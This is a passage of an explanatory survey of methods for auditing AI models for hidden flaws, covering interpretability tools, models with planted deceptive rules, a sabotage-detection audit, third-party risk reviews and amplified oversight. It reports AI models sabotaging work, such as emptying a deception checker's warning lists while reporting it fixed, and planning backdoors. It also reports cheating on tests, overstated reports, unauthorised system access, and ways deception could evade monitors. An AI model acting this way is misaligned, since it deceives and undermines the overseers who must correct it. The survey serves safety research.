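Finally, the agent may see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One subject cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers and presenting the result as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already knows the answer can easily see the connection, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another subject grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

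Better software can make an agent use a tool more often and filter out some of the noise, as the helper models and the researchers' own filters did, but coming up with the right explanation depends more on the agent's ability. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their results don't show what the best current agents could do, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model.

### Models that won't explain themselves

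When an agent with an interpretability tool does well in an audit, the tool may have revealed something about the audited model's internals, or the agent might have learnt just as much by asking the model to explain itself. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by controlling the model's explanations of itself.

Researchers trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions. Each copy receives ten facts and follows a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. In one scenario, a copy decides whether to break a safety policy. It might say yes only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learnt to explain their true rule, another third learnt to give no explanation, and the rest learnt to explain a false rule based on unrelated facts, such as the user's trust score.

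The auditor sees ten of the model's decisions and the output of at most one tool for those cases. It writes down its guess at the rule behind the decisions, and another language model uses that guess to predict the remaining 90. When there is a tool, the auditor always receives its output, so a poor result can't come from failing to use the tool.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If A is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, then

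A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √[½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)].

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output would reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If it is zero, the tool adds nothing for an auditor that makes perfect use of its information. A real auditor can still benefit from a tool that highlights something the auditor had overlooked in the ten decisions.

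When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These methods estimate how much the decision would change if each fact in the input changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable improvement. The logit lens treats an intermediate layer as though it were the last and reads off the words the model would produce.

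Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that most of the tools mainly detected which facts the model represented, while the gradient methods were better at detecting which ones affected its decision. A model that has just read that logging is off represents that fact whether or not it affects the decision. An automated search for better methods ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours and improved only slightly on the gradient methods.

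This is discouraging, because auditors would most need interpretability tools when a model hides its reasons. The rules in Pando are also much simpler than a plan to deceive. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle in this easier setting are unlikely to handle a real audit. But the setting may have been harder than it looked, because the training that planted the rules also damaged the models.

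### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace examined this damage in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. (A model organism is a model with a deliberately planted flaw.) They compared 80 of the Pando models that gave no explanation with the original Gemma. The quality of the Pando models' ordinary conversation had fallen to 86% of the original's. Their written reasoning scored 47% on a scale where 100% means that a judge can't tell it from the original's.

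Zhong and colleagues had planted the 80 rules by training the models to copy the desired answers. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. This restored much of the general ability the models had lost. The logit lens also tended to improve most at finding the rule in the models that had regained the most ability. Some of its poor results in Pando may therefore have come from the way the rules were planted.

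A damaged model isn't always harder to audit, however. Wang and colleagues also gave copies of Llama 3.1 8B one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. An AI agent audited 163 of these models three times each, after seeing ten cases that showed the bias. It did best on the racial bias and worst on the age bias. All three interpretability tools helped it find the racial bias, but altering activations to encourage honesty made it worse at finding the age bias.

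The tools uncovered more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. Using chat alone, the agent also did better when the model it was auditing tended to mention the bias in its written reasoning. These correlations don't establish that damage to the models' abilities caused the differences, but they do mean that nobody can correct for unrealistic training by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

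Developers can make planted flaws somewhat more realistic. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the weights after training, Wang and colleagues use the mixture

(1 − q)W₀ + qW₁.

In one model with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before and brought the model's other behaviour closer to the original. Below 0.8 the bias began to weaken, and at 0.6 it was too weak to count as planted.

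Even a well-made planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a flaw that develops gradually throughout training could be more spread out. The models they tested had learnt to deny a particular habit, but none was trying to work out what the auditor suspected, as a deceptive model might.

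The rules of the games also help the auditor. Every AuditBench subject has a planted behaviour, and the agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right. On a real model, all ten could be wrong, and somebody would have to check each one. But an agent may also find a genuine flaw inherited from the original Llama and get no credit for it. The success rates are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for estimating how many flaws an audit of a new model would miss. Even the comparison is reliable only if it holds across several ways of planting the flaw.

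Auditing agents have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, drift into expressing spiritual bliss. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that the Petri tool elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse in tests of 14 leading models.

Some discoveries about real models are harder to interpret. TAO Daily describes how the investigator found a part of Claude Opus 4 linked to misinformation, stimulated it, and got the model to write a fake news story connecting vaccines with autism. This shows that someone with access to the model's internals can get around its safety training, but not that the model would write such a story without the interference.

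Nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so nobody can calculate what share of them an agent finds. Boyer reports that the investigator missed some subtler problems in production models, including blackmail and a tendency to act without permission. Developers learn of such misses only when a person or another method finds the behaviour.

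## What people add to an automated audit

Claude models help Anthropic build their successors by writing research code, generating training data, monitoring other AI agents and helping judge whether newly trained models are safe. A model with the goal of harming the company could use this work to make the next model less safe. Anthropic argues that this isn't happening, based partly on the audits it runs before each release. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether such an audit would catch a model attempting sabotage, and how much of the auditing the human auditor did.

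### Five models and two hours

All five models in the test came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal code. The two harmless models were that version itself and a copy trained further on documents about how Claude should behave. The researchers trained the other three to sabotage Anthropic. To make the training examples, they told a model to sabotage work for the company and let it plan in a scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the plan, leaving only the model's actions.

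One saboteur model learnt from examples of the worst damage it could do, such as deleting test data while claiming to clean up. The other two learnt from subtler examples, though these included some open sabotage. One of those two also learnt from invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically. None of the three learnt to hide from an audit.

The auditing agent Petri then tested the models with the settings Anthropic uses before releasing a model. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 written instructions, scored them, and wrote a summary report on each model. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

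Bowman identified all five correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each harmless model. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, so the score alone is only moderate evidence. The transcripts are more convincing. In one, an engineer asked a model to repair a crashing program that checks AI outputs for signs of deception. The model emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the service was fixed. In another, a model refused an employee's unauthorised order to release an AI system. But in its written reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that if this was a test, refusing might earn it more freedom later.

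Without Bowman, the audit would have exposed only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. The agent didn't identify the other two as saboteurs in its summaries of them, and their average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models. But it almost always flagged the sabotage correctly when it scored and summarised individual transcripts. Bowman found most of the damning examples by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including scores for bizarre behaviour.

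### How the evidence disappears

A small number of damning transcripts hardly changes an average. Suppose an agent scores 2,000 transcripts from each of two models on a scale from 0 to 10. The harmless model is somewhat erratic, and its scores average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The saboteur behaves the same way in 1,990 transcripts and commits open sabotage in the other ten, which all score 10. The saboteur's average is

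(1,990 × 1.5 + 10 × 10)/2,000 ≈ 1.54.

The models' averages differ by about 0.04, and chance alone would typically move either average by about that much from one audit to the next. It would take about 30 damning transcripts from the saboteur to make the gap twice the size of a typical chance difference. But anyone who sorts the transcripts by score will find the ten damning ones near the top.

The harmless models in the real test made the problem worse, because extra training had left them more erratic than the Claude models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues say the scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. That wouldn't help an auditor who can only compare a new model with the released one, because both harmless models also had higher, meaning worse, average scores than the released one. A high average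 could therefore mean sabotage or just a badly behaved model.

Software could take over part of Bowman's work, such as sorting transcripts. It is harder to judge whether a strange transcript reflects a goal or a mistake. One of the harmless models, while acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman looked for other clear examples of sabotage by that model, found none, and left the question open.

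People also contribute before an audit starts. Anthropic advises Petri's users to write specific instructions for each scenario, because the models aren't particularly good at inventing strategies from scratch. Its researchers also had to correct early versions of Petri's agent that asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal, or badgered the model being tested until it misbehaved. To make the summaries more reliable, they had the scoring model copy out the relevant passages before interpreting them, which substantially reduced invented details. They still recommend checking its scores against a small set of transcripts that people have read.

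### What the saboteurs made easy

These sabotaging models were easier to catch than a careful one would be. They sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to notice. Their written reasoning also sometimes revealed their intentions, possibly because of how the researchers had trained the models. A model that detected the audit could have behaved well throughout.

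The audit used the models' behaviour and written reasoning but not their activations, so it can't show whether interpretability tools would have helped Bowman, or whether a person would add as much to an audit that used them. Bowman was the only human auditor, and he already knew Anthropic's models and methods well. Another researcher might have done worse in the same two hours. Even Bowman missed some evidence, including one saboteur's statement that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. The model wrote this when given the words "The next time I'm deployed," to continue.

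Reading the worst transcripts would be much less useful against a model that only makes its work slightly worse. Suppose a model fails 12% of its tasks for Anthropic and 8% of similar tasks for other companies. Every failure looks like an honest mistake, so the auditor has to compare the failure rates. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size with 100 tasks of each kind, but rarely would with 1,000. Even then, the auditor would have to check that Anthropic's tasks weren't harder. Treutlein and colleagues haven't seen their current agents carry out this kind of investigation effectively.

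### Can people rely on the agent's report?

A person who reads only an agent's report depends on the agent to notice what matters and describe it accurately. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents built on recent models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best result achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and their write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

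In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models that attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. When people graded the results against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

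The scores don't measure how often an auditing agent's report would be wrong, because they didn't come from audits. But the weaknesses resemble those seen in auditing agents. Anthropic's 2025 investigator often fixated on an early hypothesis, and the summaries in the saboteur test left out the most important findings. The November results suggest that newer models still have these problems.

An overstated report can do more harm in an audit than in ordinary research. If an agent wrongly claims to have found a flaw, a person can read the transcript and reject the claim. But when the agent wrongly claims to have searched thoroughly and found nothing, there is no such transcript to check, so the person has to examine what the agent tried.

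Sometimes a person also has to decide that a test has produced no usable result. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, describes METR's attempt to measure the length of software task the model could complete half the time, where length is the time a person would take. The model cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated. Counting the cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, counting it as success gave more than 270, and leaving out those attempts gave 71, with a range of uncertainty from 13 to 11,400. METR concluded that none of these measurements was robust.

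### Reviewing the inspection itself

People can also check whether an inspection supports the conclusion the developer draws from it. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very capable of causing harm covertly. It also argues that the misalignment it knows about, meaning goals or behaviour its developers don't want, should do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. An alignment assessment is one of four supports for the last claim. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument.

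Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but couldn't repeat its tests. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. The reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

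Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

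An assurance that rests on a model's limited capabilities weakens as models improve. Anthropic would then need better evidence about its models' goals, and Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. How much a clean result should reassure us depends on how likely the audit is to catch a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6% if the audit catches 95% of dangerous models, but only to about 7% if it catches 30%.

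METR has been less favourable about other parts of Anthropic's case. In May 2026, it found that an earlier report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). It then wrote an updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

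The reviewers' access has varied widely. For a 2025 review, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, it read passages that were left out of the public version of another report and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). The November review was part of a much larger project, for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published findings on the pace of its research, saying competitors could use it. It has since said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access. Critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

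Even with better access, reviewers would still have to work out what to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. They report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks the evidence needs to be open to others so that standards can develop.

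### Where to spend a person's time

Bowman read the transcripts with the highest scores, which works well if the scoring model detects the misbehaviour. If it doesn't, a person needs to read transcripts with lower scores. In the earlier example, ten of the 2,000 transcripts contain sabotage. Suppose a person has time to read 50. The table shows the chance of reading at least one of the ten when the scoring model ranks them all near the top, and when it mistakes them for good work and ranks them near the bottom.

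| Transcripts the person reads | The agent recognises the sabotage | The agent misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 with the highest scores | 100% | 0% |
| 50 at random | 22% | 22% |
| The 25 with the highest scores and 25 at random | 100% | 12% |

Splitting the time has no downside in the first case and gives the person a small chance of finding the sabotage in the second. Someone reading only at random would need more than 500 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing the sabotage, and would also have to recognise it.

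Random sampling is more useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. If a reader finds no examples in a random sample of n transcripts, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes how Anthropic tested whether that model was refusing or deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the final model and other versions, and had a model grade them. If a perfect grader found no cases, the rate would be below about 0.3% with the same confidence. People can read some of the same transcripts to check how often the grader is wrong. Even a single case might matter, though, and a rate of 0.3% could still mean thousands of cases among a few million transcripts.

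Neither approach helps if the relevant transcripts are missing from the collection. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Claude was meant to be taking cybersecurity tests in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the internet. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It had used an AI agent to find those transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident.

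Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. At one minute each, a person would have needed more than 75 working years to read them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, but Anthropic had already found the fourth while preparing transcripts for METR to examine.

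## A stronger version of the model as its overseer

A person can read only a small share of what a modern model produces, and an AI agent that reads the rest may miss what matters. Amplification is meant to solve both problems by having a person lead the inspection and consult as many copies of the model as the question needs.

### A person with many copies

Suppose a person has to decide whether a program of 100,000 lines contains a backdoor, and a model M can reliably review only 500 lines at a time. The person splits the program into 200 pieces, gives each piece to a copy of M, and asks what the piece does. One copy reports that the program accepts an old test password when the clock shows a date before 2020. Another reports that any user can change the clock. Neither fact alone shows that there is a backdoor, so the person asks a third copy whether a user could combine them to log in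 as the owner. The copy answers yes, and the person concludes that the program has a backdoor.

In his 2020 overview of 11 safety proposals, Hubinger calls this procedure, in which a person answers a question with access to M, Amp(M). Amp(M) can answer questions that neither M nor the person could answer alone. The developers can then train M to give the same answers in a single step, a method called imitative amplification. The improved M makes Amp(M) stronger, and the developers repeat the process. If each round let M handle ten times as much code, three rounds would take it from 500 lines to 500,000. M can also take the person's place in some cases, such as when it is confident.

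If M imitated perfectly in every round, its answers would match those of an enormous tree of people, each able to pass parts of the question to others. Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The main reason to hope HCH would be safe is that only people make decisions in it. But people can make mistakes or follow a bad policy, and some problems, such as those that take a sudden insight, may not divide into parts, so adding more people may not help.

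A more recent name for the general idea is amplified oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the goal as a verdict as good as a person could give if they understood all of an AI system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. The method is again to break a question that is too hard for people to supervise into questions they can supervise, or are at least expected to be able to.

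Amp(M) inspects M when it is asked a question about M. One copy of M can't read all of M's weights, so each copy could examine one section with interpretability tools and summarise it for the others. The person then combines the summaries, as with the program.

### From an input to a description

Adversarial training usually needs an actual input that makes the model fail. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied it as a way to prevent catastrophic failures. They generated examples that made a story-continuation model fail, then trained the model on them. This can't be done for a situation nobody can produce, such as one involving the factors of RSA-2048.

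Christiano's solution is to let the adversary describe the situation instead. The description is called a pseudo-input. Mathematically, it is a test α that is true of some inputs and false of others, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". This is the relaxation in relaxed adversarial training. In Christiano's version, each round has three steps:

1. *The adversary.* Ask Amp(M) for a pseudo-input on which M is especially likely to do something unacceptable. Call it α.
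2. *The checker.* Ask Amp(M) whether M is unacceptable on α. Let C(M, α) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.
3. *The penalty.* Train M to reduce C(M, α) while it also learns its ordinary task.

Christiano wants the set of pseudo-inputs to meet two requirements. Behaving acceptably on all of them should be easy enough for M, and the adversary should be able to easily find one on which M misbehaves, if any exist. The first requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make M want to kill everyone", because M would fail by definition. But a rule that excludes every unfair description may be hard to write. A yes-or-no verdict also gives a far-fetched situation the same weight as a common one.

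*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* therefore replaces the verdict with a probability:

penalty = P(α) × P(unacceptable | α).

The first factor is the chance that an input in deployment fits the description, and the second is the chance that M behaves unacceptably on such an input. Amp(M) estimates both. The table gives invented estimates for a coding model.

| Situation | Chance that an input fits | Chance of unacceptable behaviour if it does | Unacceptable actions per billion inputs |
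|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary request to fix a bug | 60% | 1 in 10 million | 60 |
| M has an administrator's password and the logs are off | 0.1% | 20% | 200,000 |
| The input contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in a million | 99% | 990 |

The adversary should choose the second situation, which gives a penalty of 0.0002. If training then makes M as reliable there as it is with ordinary bugs, that situation accounts for only 0.1 unacceptable actions per billion inputs, so the adversary switches to the RSA-2048 trigger. Training can penalise M for this trigger even though nobody has factored the number.

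With this penalty, the developers no longer need to ban unfair descriptions. If the adversary proposes "any input on which M behaves unacceptably", the second factor is 1, but the first is small if such inputs are rare. But this description doesn't help the overseer, because Amp(M) still has to work out how common those inputs are, which is the original problem.

A narrow description can make the penalty too small. If M has ten separate triggers, each causing 200,000 unacceptable actions per billion inputs, a description of one trigger covers only a tenth of those actions. A reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that the penalty equals M's overall rate of unacceptable actions only if the description covers all of them.

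Small rates can also add up. A model that takes 990 unacceptable actions per billion inputs has about a 63% chance of taking at least one over a million independent inputs. Hubinger gives an alternative penalty based on whether the situation arises at any point in deployment.

The meaning of some of these probabilities isn't obvious, because what a fixed network would do is a matter of calculation, not chance. Hubinger suggests instead asking Amp(M) for the most it would pay for a contract that pays $1 if M behaves unacceptably in the situation, with a full refund if the situation doesn't arise. A price of 20 cents corresponds to a probability of 20%.

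The developers could skip the adversary and ask Amp(M) how likely M is to behave unacceptably. Hubinger thinks keeping the adversary has two advantages, since the developers can limit it to descriptions that are easy to check and can train it separately by rewarding it for finding situations where M is likely to fail. But a separate adversary would itself have to be safe. Hubinger suggests restricting its job, for instance to proving theorems, so that it isn't exposed to enough of the world to learn complex deception.

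### When the overseer depends on a bad model

The whole penalty comes from Amp(M), which relies on M. If M has a hostile goal, its copies may mislead the person, who may then approve M. In the backdoor example, the copy that read the clock code could mislead the person by leaving out just one sentence. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem.

He expects people will have to take part in amplification, at least at first, to make Amp(M) more trustworthy than M. He also points out that the method only has to work for the models that training passes through, not for every possible M. If M starts out acceptable and the penalty keeps it that way, the overseer never has to rely on a misaligned M.

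It also helps to build the overseer from an earlier, trusted version of M, if the overseer checks M often enough. Suppose M would need at least 1,000 further training steps before it could deceive that version. If the overseer checks M within 999 steps, M can't yet hide a fault, and the overseer can search back through those steps to find where the fault began.

One reader of the 2020 overview described a possible failure in which M suddenly realises that its goals differ from people's and decides to hide the difference. When a person asks the earlier version to check M for deception, that version may come to the same realisation and make the same decision. Hubinger replied that the earlier version would already have been unsafe, because it was always going to turn deceptive once it had this thought. The overseer would have to detect that tendency in advance, which he agreed could be quite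 difficult.

### What an honest overseer still has to do

Even if Amp(M) is trustworthy, it has to be good enough at its job to keep M acceptable. Hubinger calls this the oversight problem. Let ε be the highest chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment that the developers will tolerate. He sets four conditions:

1. If the overseer puts the chance below ε, it really is below ε.
2. If a model's true chance is above ε, some description would convince the overseer of this.
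3. The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
4. The developers can find, without too much difficulty, a model that the overseer is confident is below ε.

The first condition requires the overseer to predict what deployment will be like. This is risky because M is part of the overseer, and if M has to learn how deployment differs from training, it may also learn when it could misbehave without being corrected. The prediction is also partly circular, because a powerful model can change the world it is deployed in, and the penalty affects which model training produces. One reader suggested that the overseer instead estimate what would happen if training stopped immediately and the developers released M as it was.

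The second and third conditions are easier to meet because the overseer can treat anything it doesn't understand as a possible danger. The fourth is harder because this caution also counts against good models. Suppose ε is one in a million and M is in fact harmless. The overseer understands all of M except one small part. It estimates a 1% chance that this part contains a fault, and such a fault would cause a disaster in one deployment out of a thousand. It therefore puts the chance of disaster per deployment at one in 100,000, ten times the limit, and M fails. M can pass only if further study reduces the 1% to 0.1%.

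The developers could meet the limit with a model so simple that the overseer understands all of it, but such a model would be of little use. Nobody knows whether a competitive model can be transparent enough to approve. If none can, Hubinger thinks his proposal has little chance of working.

### Three ways to make a model transparent

Hubinger distinguishes transparency by inspection, by training and by architecture. With transparency by inspection, developers building a model to plan a shop's deliveries, for example, would train it as usual and then use interpretability tools to find out what it is optimizing for. This requires no change to the training, but the finished network may be too complex to interpret.

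Transparency by training also rewards the model for being easy to understand. For example, the model could score higher when the overseer can predict the model's next plan from its activations. The risk is that the model learns to present a simple picture that leaves something out.

With transparency by architecture, developers divide the network into parts in advance, perhaps keeping its knowledge of roads and customers separate from its objective. The overseer then only has to search the part meant for the objective, unless training has put some of it elsewhere.

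Hubinger expects developers to need some combination of the three. In his sketch of a network built in separate parts, for example, inspection checks that each part contains only what it should, and training rewards the model for keeping the parts separate. One reader doubted that future models would divide neatly into knowledge, search and objective, since many kinds of intelligent thought probably don't fit these categories.

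### Checking at intervals or training on the check

In the 2020 overview, Hubinger compares relaxed adversarial training with intermittent oversight. Under intermittent oversight, Amp(M) inspects M each time the developers update the version that the person consults. The developers continue only if M passes. If it fails, they can fix the fault or try another approach, but they don't train M to get a better verdict. One of the 11 proposals uses intermittent oversight, and five use relaxed adversarial training.

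| | Intermittent oversight | Relaxed adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| When the overseer checks M | At intervals | Throughout training |
| What follows a bad verdict | The developers stop and look for the fault | Training changes M's weights to improve the verdict |
| How deception could get through | It starts between checks, and M hides it | Training hides the signs that the overseer looks for |
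| Why the method could be too costly | M may never become transparent enough to pass | The overseer has much more work to do |

Intermittent oversight depends on checking often enough. If the model becomes deceptive between two checks, it has time to disguise its reasoning before the next one. Relaxed adversarial training can push the model away from deception from the start, so the overseer may never have to catch a model that is already deceptive.

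This takes more of the overseer's time. Suppose a training run has a million steps and each check takes a minute. Checking every 10,000 steps takes less than two hours, while checking at every step, one after another, would take almost two years. But training M to pass makes it more likely the developers will end up with a model the overseer approves. Hubinger doesn't say which method would take less work overall. He thinks it depends largely on whether training on the verdict makes models more or less transparent.

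In both methods, the overseer is at least as strong as the models M has learnt to imitate. M could still become stronger than the overseer by finding a more efficient way to do what those models do. Even a stronger overseer could fail if hiding deception is easier than detecting it.

Another amplification method is to train M to produce answers that Amp(M) approves of, rather than to imitate Amp(M). M might then find ideas that no person would have thought of, and become a more helpful part of the overseer. But it would also have a direct incentive to fool the person into approving bad answers. Hubinger worries that such a model would be more likely to hide facts during oversight or to make its internals harder to read.

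### Passing the check without being safe

Suppose ten of 100 trained models are dangerous, and an inspector flags nine of them and none of the harmless ones. If the developers discard those nine, one of the remaining 91 models is dangerous, or about 1.1%. If the developers instead train the nine flagged models until they pass, and this removes the danger in seven and hides it in two, then all 100 models pass and three of them are dangerous.

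Having three dangerous models is much better than having ten, and the developers haven't had to discard any models. But they can't use the same inspector to find the remaining three. If training had hidden the danger in all nine cases, there would still be ten dangerous models, all with clean reports.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar point about any AI system that helps train another. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper's weaknesses if the helper supplies its training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely when the training objective is largely independent of the helper's output, as when an interpretability tool is used only as a check. The risk also depends on how capable the main system is.

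Hubinger replies that the check has to work only until M becomes deceptive. Ordinary overfitting is still a problem, which he hopes to make easier to handle by having the inspector look for a simple property that rules out deception.

Hubinger's main candidate for the property to check is myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what Amp(M) would say, and ignores the answer's consequences. Deceiving the trainers would benefit a model only later, so a myopic model has no reason to do it. M would have to stop being myopic before it could become deceptive, and the inspector could catch that change first. According to a commenter on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger came to prefer checking a property like this directly, without pseudo-inputs.

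This would make the inspector's job easier if myopia is easy to verify. Hubinger has said that he hopes it will be, but that nobody really knows yet, or knows whether a tool could verify it without a person. Training could also overfit to a test for myopia. The two hidden faults in the example above could arise without any intent to deceive, if training happened to find a weakness in the inspector. If one of those models later becomes deceptive, the inspector may already be unable to see the relevant part of it.

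Deception may also start without a clear warning sign. A model can learn to predict what people will notice, look for ways around obstacles and prefer plans that nobody objects to. Each of these is useful and looks harmless, but together they could let the model deceive people.

### The exchange with Matthew Barnett

In 2019 Matthew Barnett gave a different reason to doubt that transparency tools would catch a deceptive model. He imagined a two-stage inspection. First, a tool turns the network into a description short enough to understand. Then an overseer about as intelligent as the model reads it and decides whether the model is deceptive.

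In Barnett's example, a network that recognises cars handles bright and dark pictures differently. The tool can't include everything in its description of the network, so it omits this difference as a minor adjustment for poor lighting. But the network has inferred that people will use it at night, and it treats darkness as the signal to misbehave. The overseer is intelligent enough to see the danger, but the description doesn't mention the part of the network that responds to darkness.

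A better tool would include that part. But Barnett argued that a tool good enough to recognise every important detail could also report whether the model was deceptive, leaving nothing for the overseer to do. He suggested training an overseer to detect deception directly from the model's network. He compared this to a pair of networks in which one generates fake images and the other learns to spot them. The second network learns which clues matter, and it could do worse if it saw only a report on shadows and lighting. Barnett acknowledged that this approach doesn't work if the overseer is a person.

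Hubinger agreed that there is little hope of catching a model that is already plotting against the tools. He thought anyone who has to judge whether an arbitrary model is deceptive has already lost, so he would use the tools during training. Barnett accepted that watching the training would probably make the result much safer, but he didn't think that judging a finished model was hopeless unless it was much smarter than the inspector. Another reader asked what examples Barnett's overseer would learn from, and why its skill would carry over to real models. Developers have plenty of models with planted flaws, but these may not resemble a model that has become deceptive on its own.

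Amplification partly answers Barnett's objection, because the person doesn't have to rely on a single description. After reading that the network recognises cars, the person can use copies of M to examine how the network handles darkness, rain or unusual angles. However, each copy still selects what to include in its summary, and the person may not think to ask about darkness.

### What researchers have tried

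No one appears to have published a trial of relaxed adversarial training as Hubinger describes it, with an amplified overseer that proposes situations and supplies the penalty. The closest recent experiment tests a narrower idea, that a model can inspect itself better than an outside model can.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes how researchers added an observer to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The observer is a second role for the model, alongside the assistant that talks to users. It shares the assistant's weights and has access to the same activations, but it answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The assistant doesn't see these questions or answers.

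The researchers trained the observer only to be accurate. It learnt to predict the assistant's behaviour before the assistant replied, and to infer hidden instructions from its replies, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. In a later stage, the observer also estimated how often the assistant would behave in a certain way if someone changed the prompt. The researchers ran the changed prompt several times to find the true rate, q, and gave the observer a higher reward the closer its estimate, p, was to q, as measured by (p − q)².

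This last task is close to estimating P(unacceptable | α), the second factor in Hubinger's penalty, but the researchers could check the answer by running the prompt. Nobody can run that check for the factors of RSA-2048, so the overseer would have to generalize from situations that people can test to ones they can't.

The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect flattery, lies told under pressure, cheating on programming tasks, false claims about being human or running code, and answers influenced by the model's own values. The scores below are averages, where a score is the chance that the inspector rates a case with the behaviour as more suspicious than one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

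| Inspector | Average score |
|---|---|
| The observer | 0.907 |
| The assistant after training to be more honest | 0.864 |
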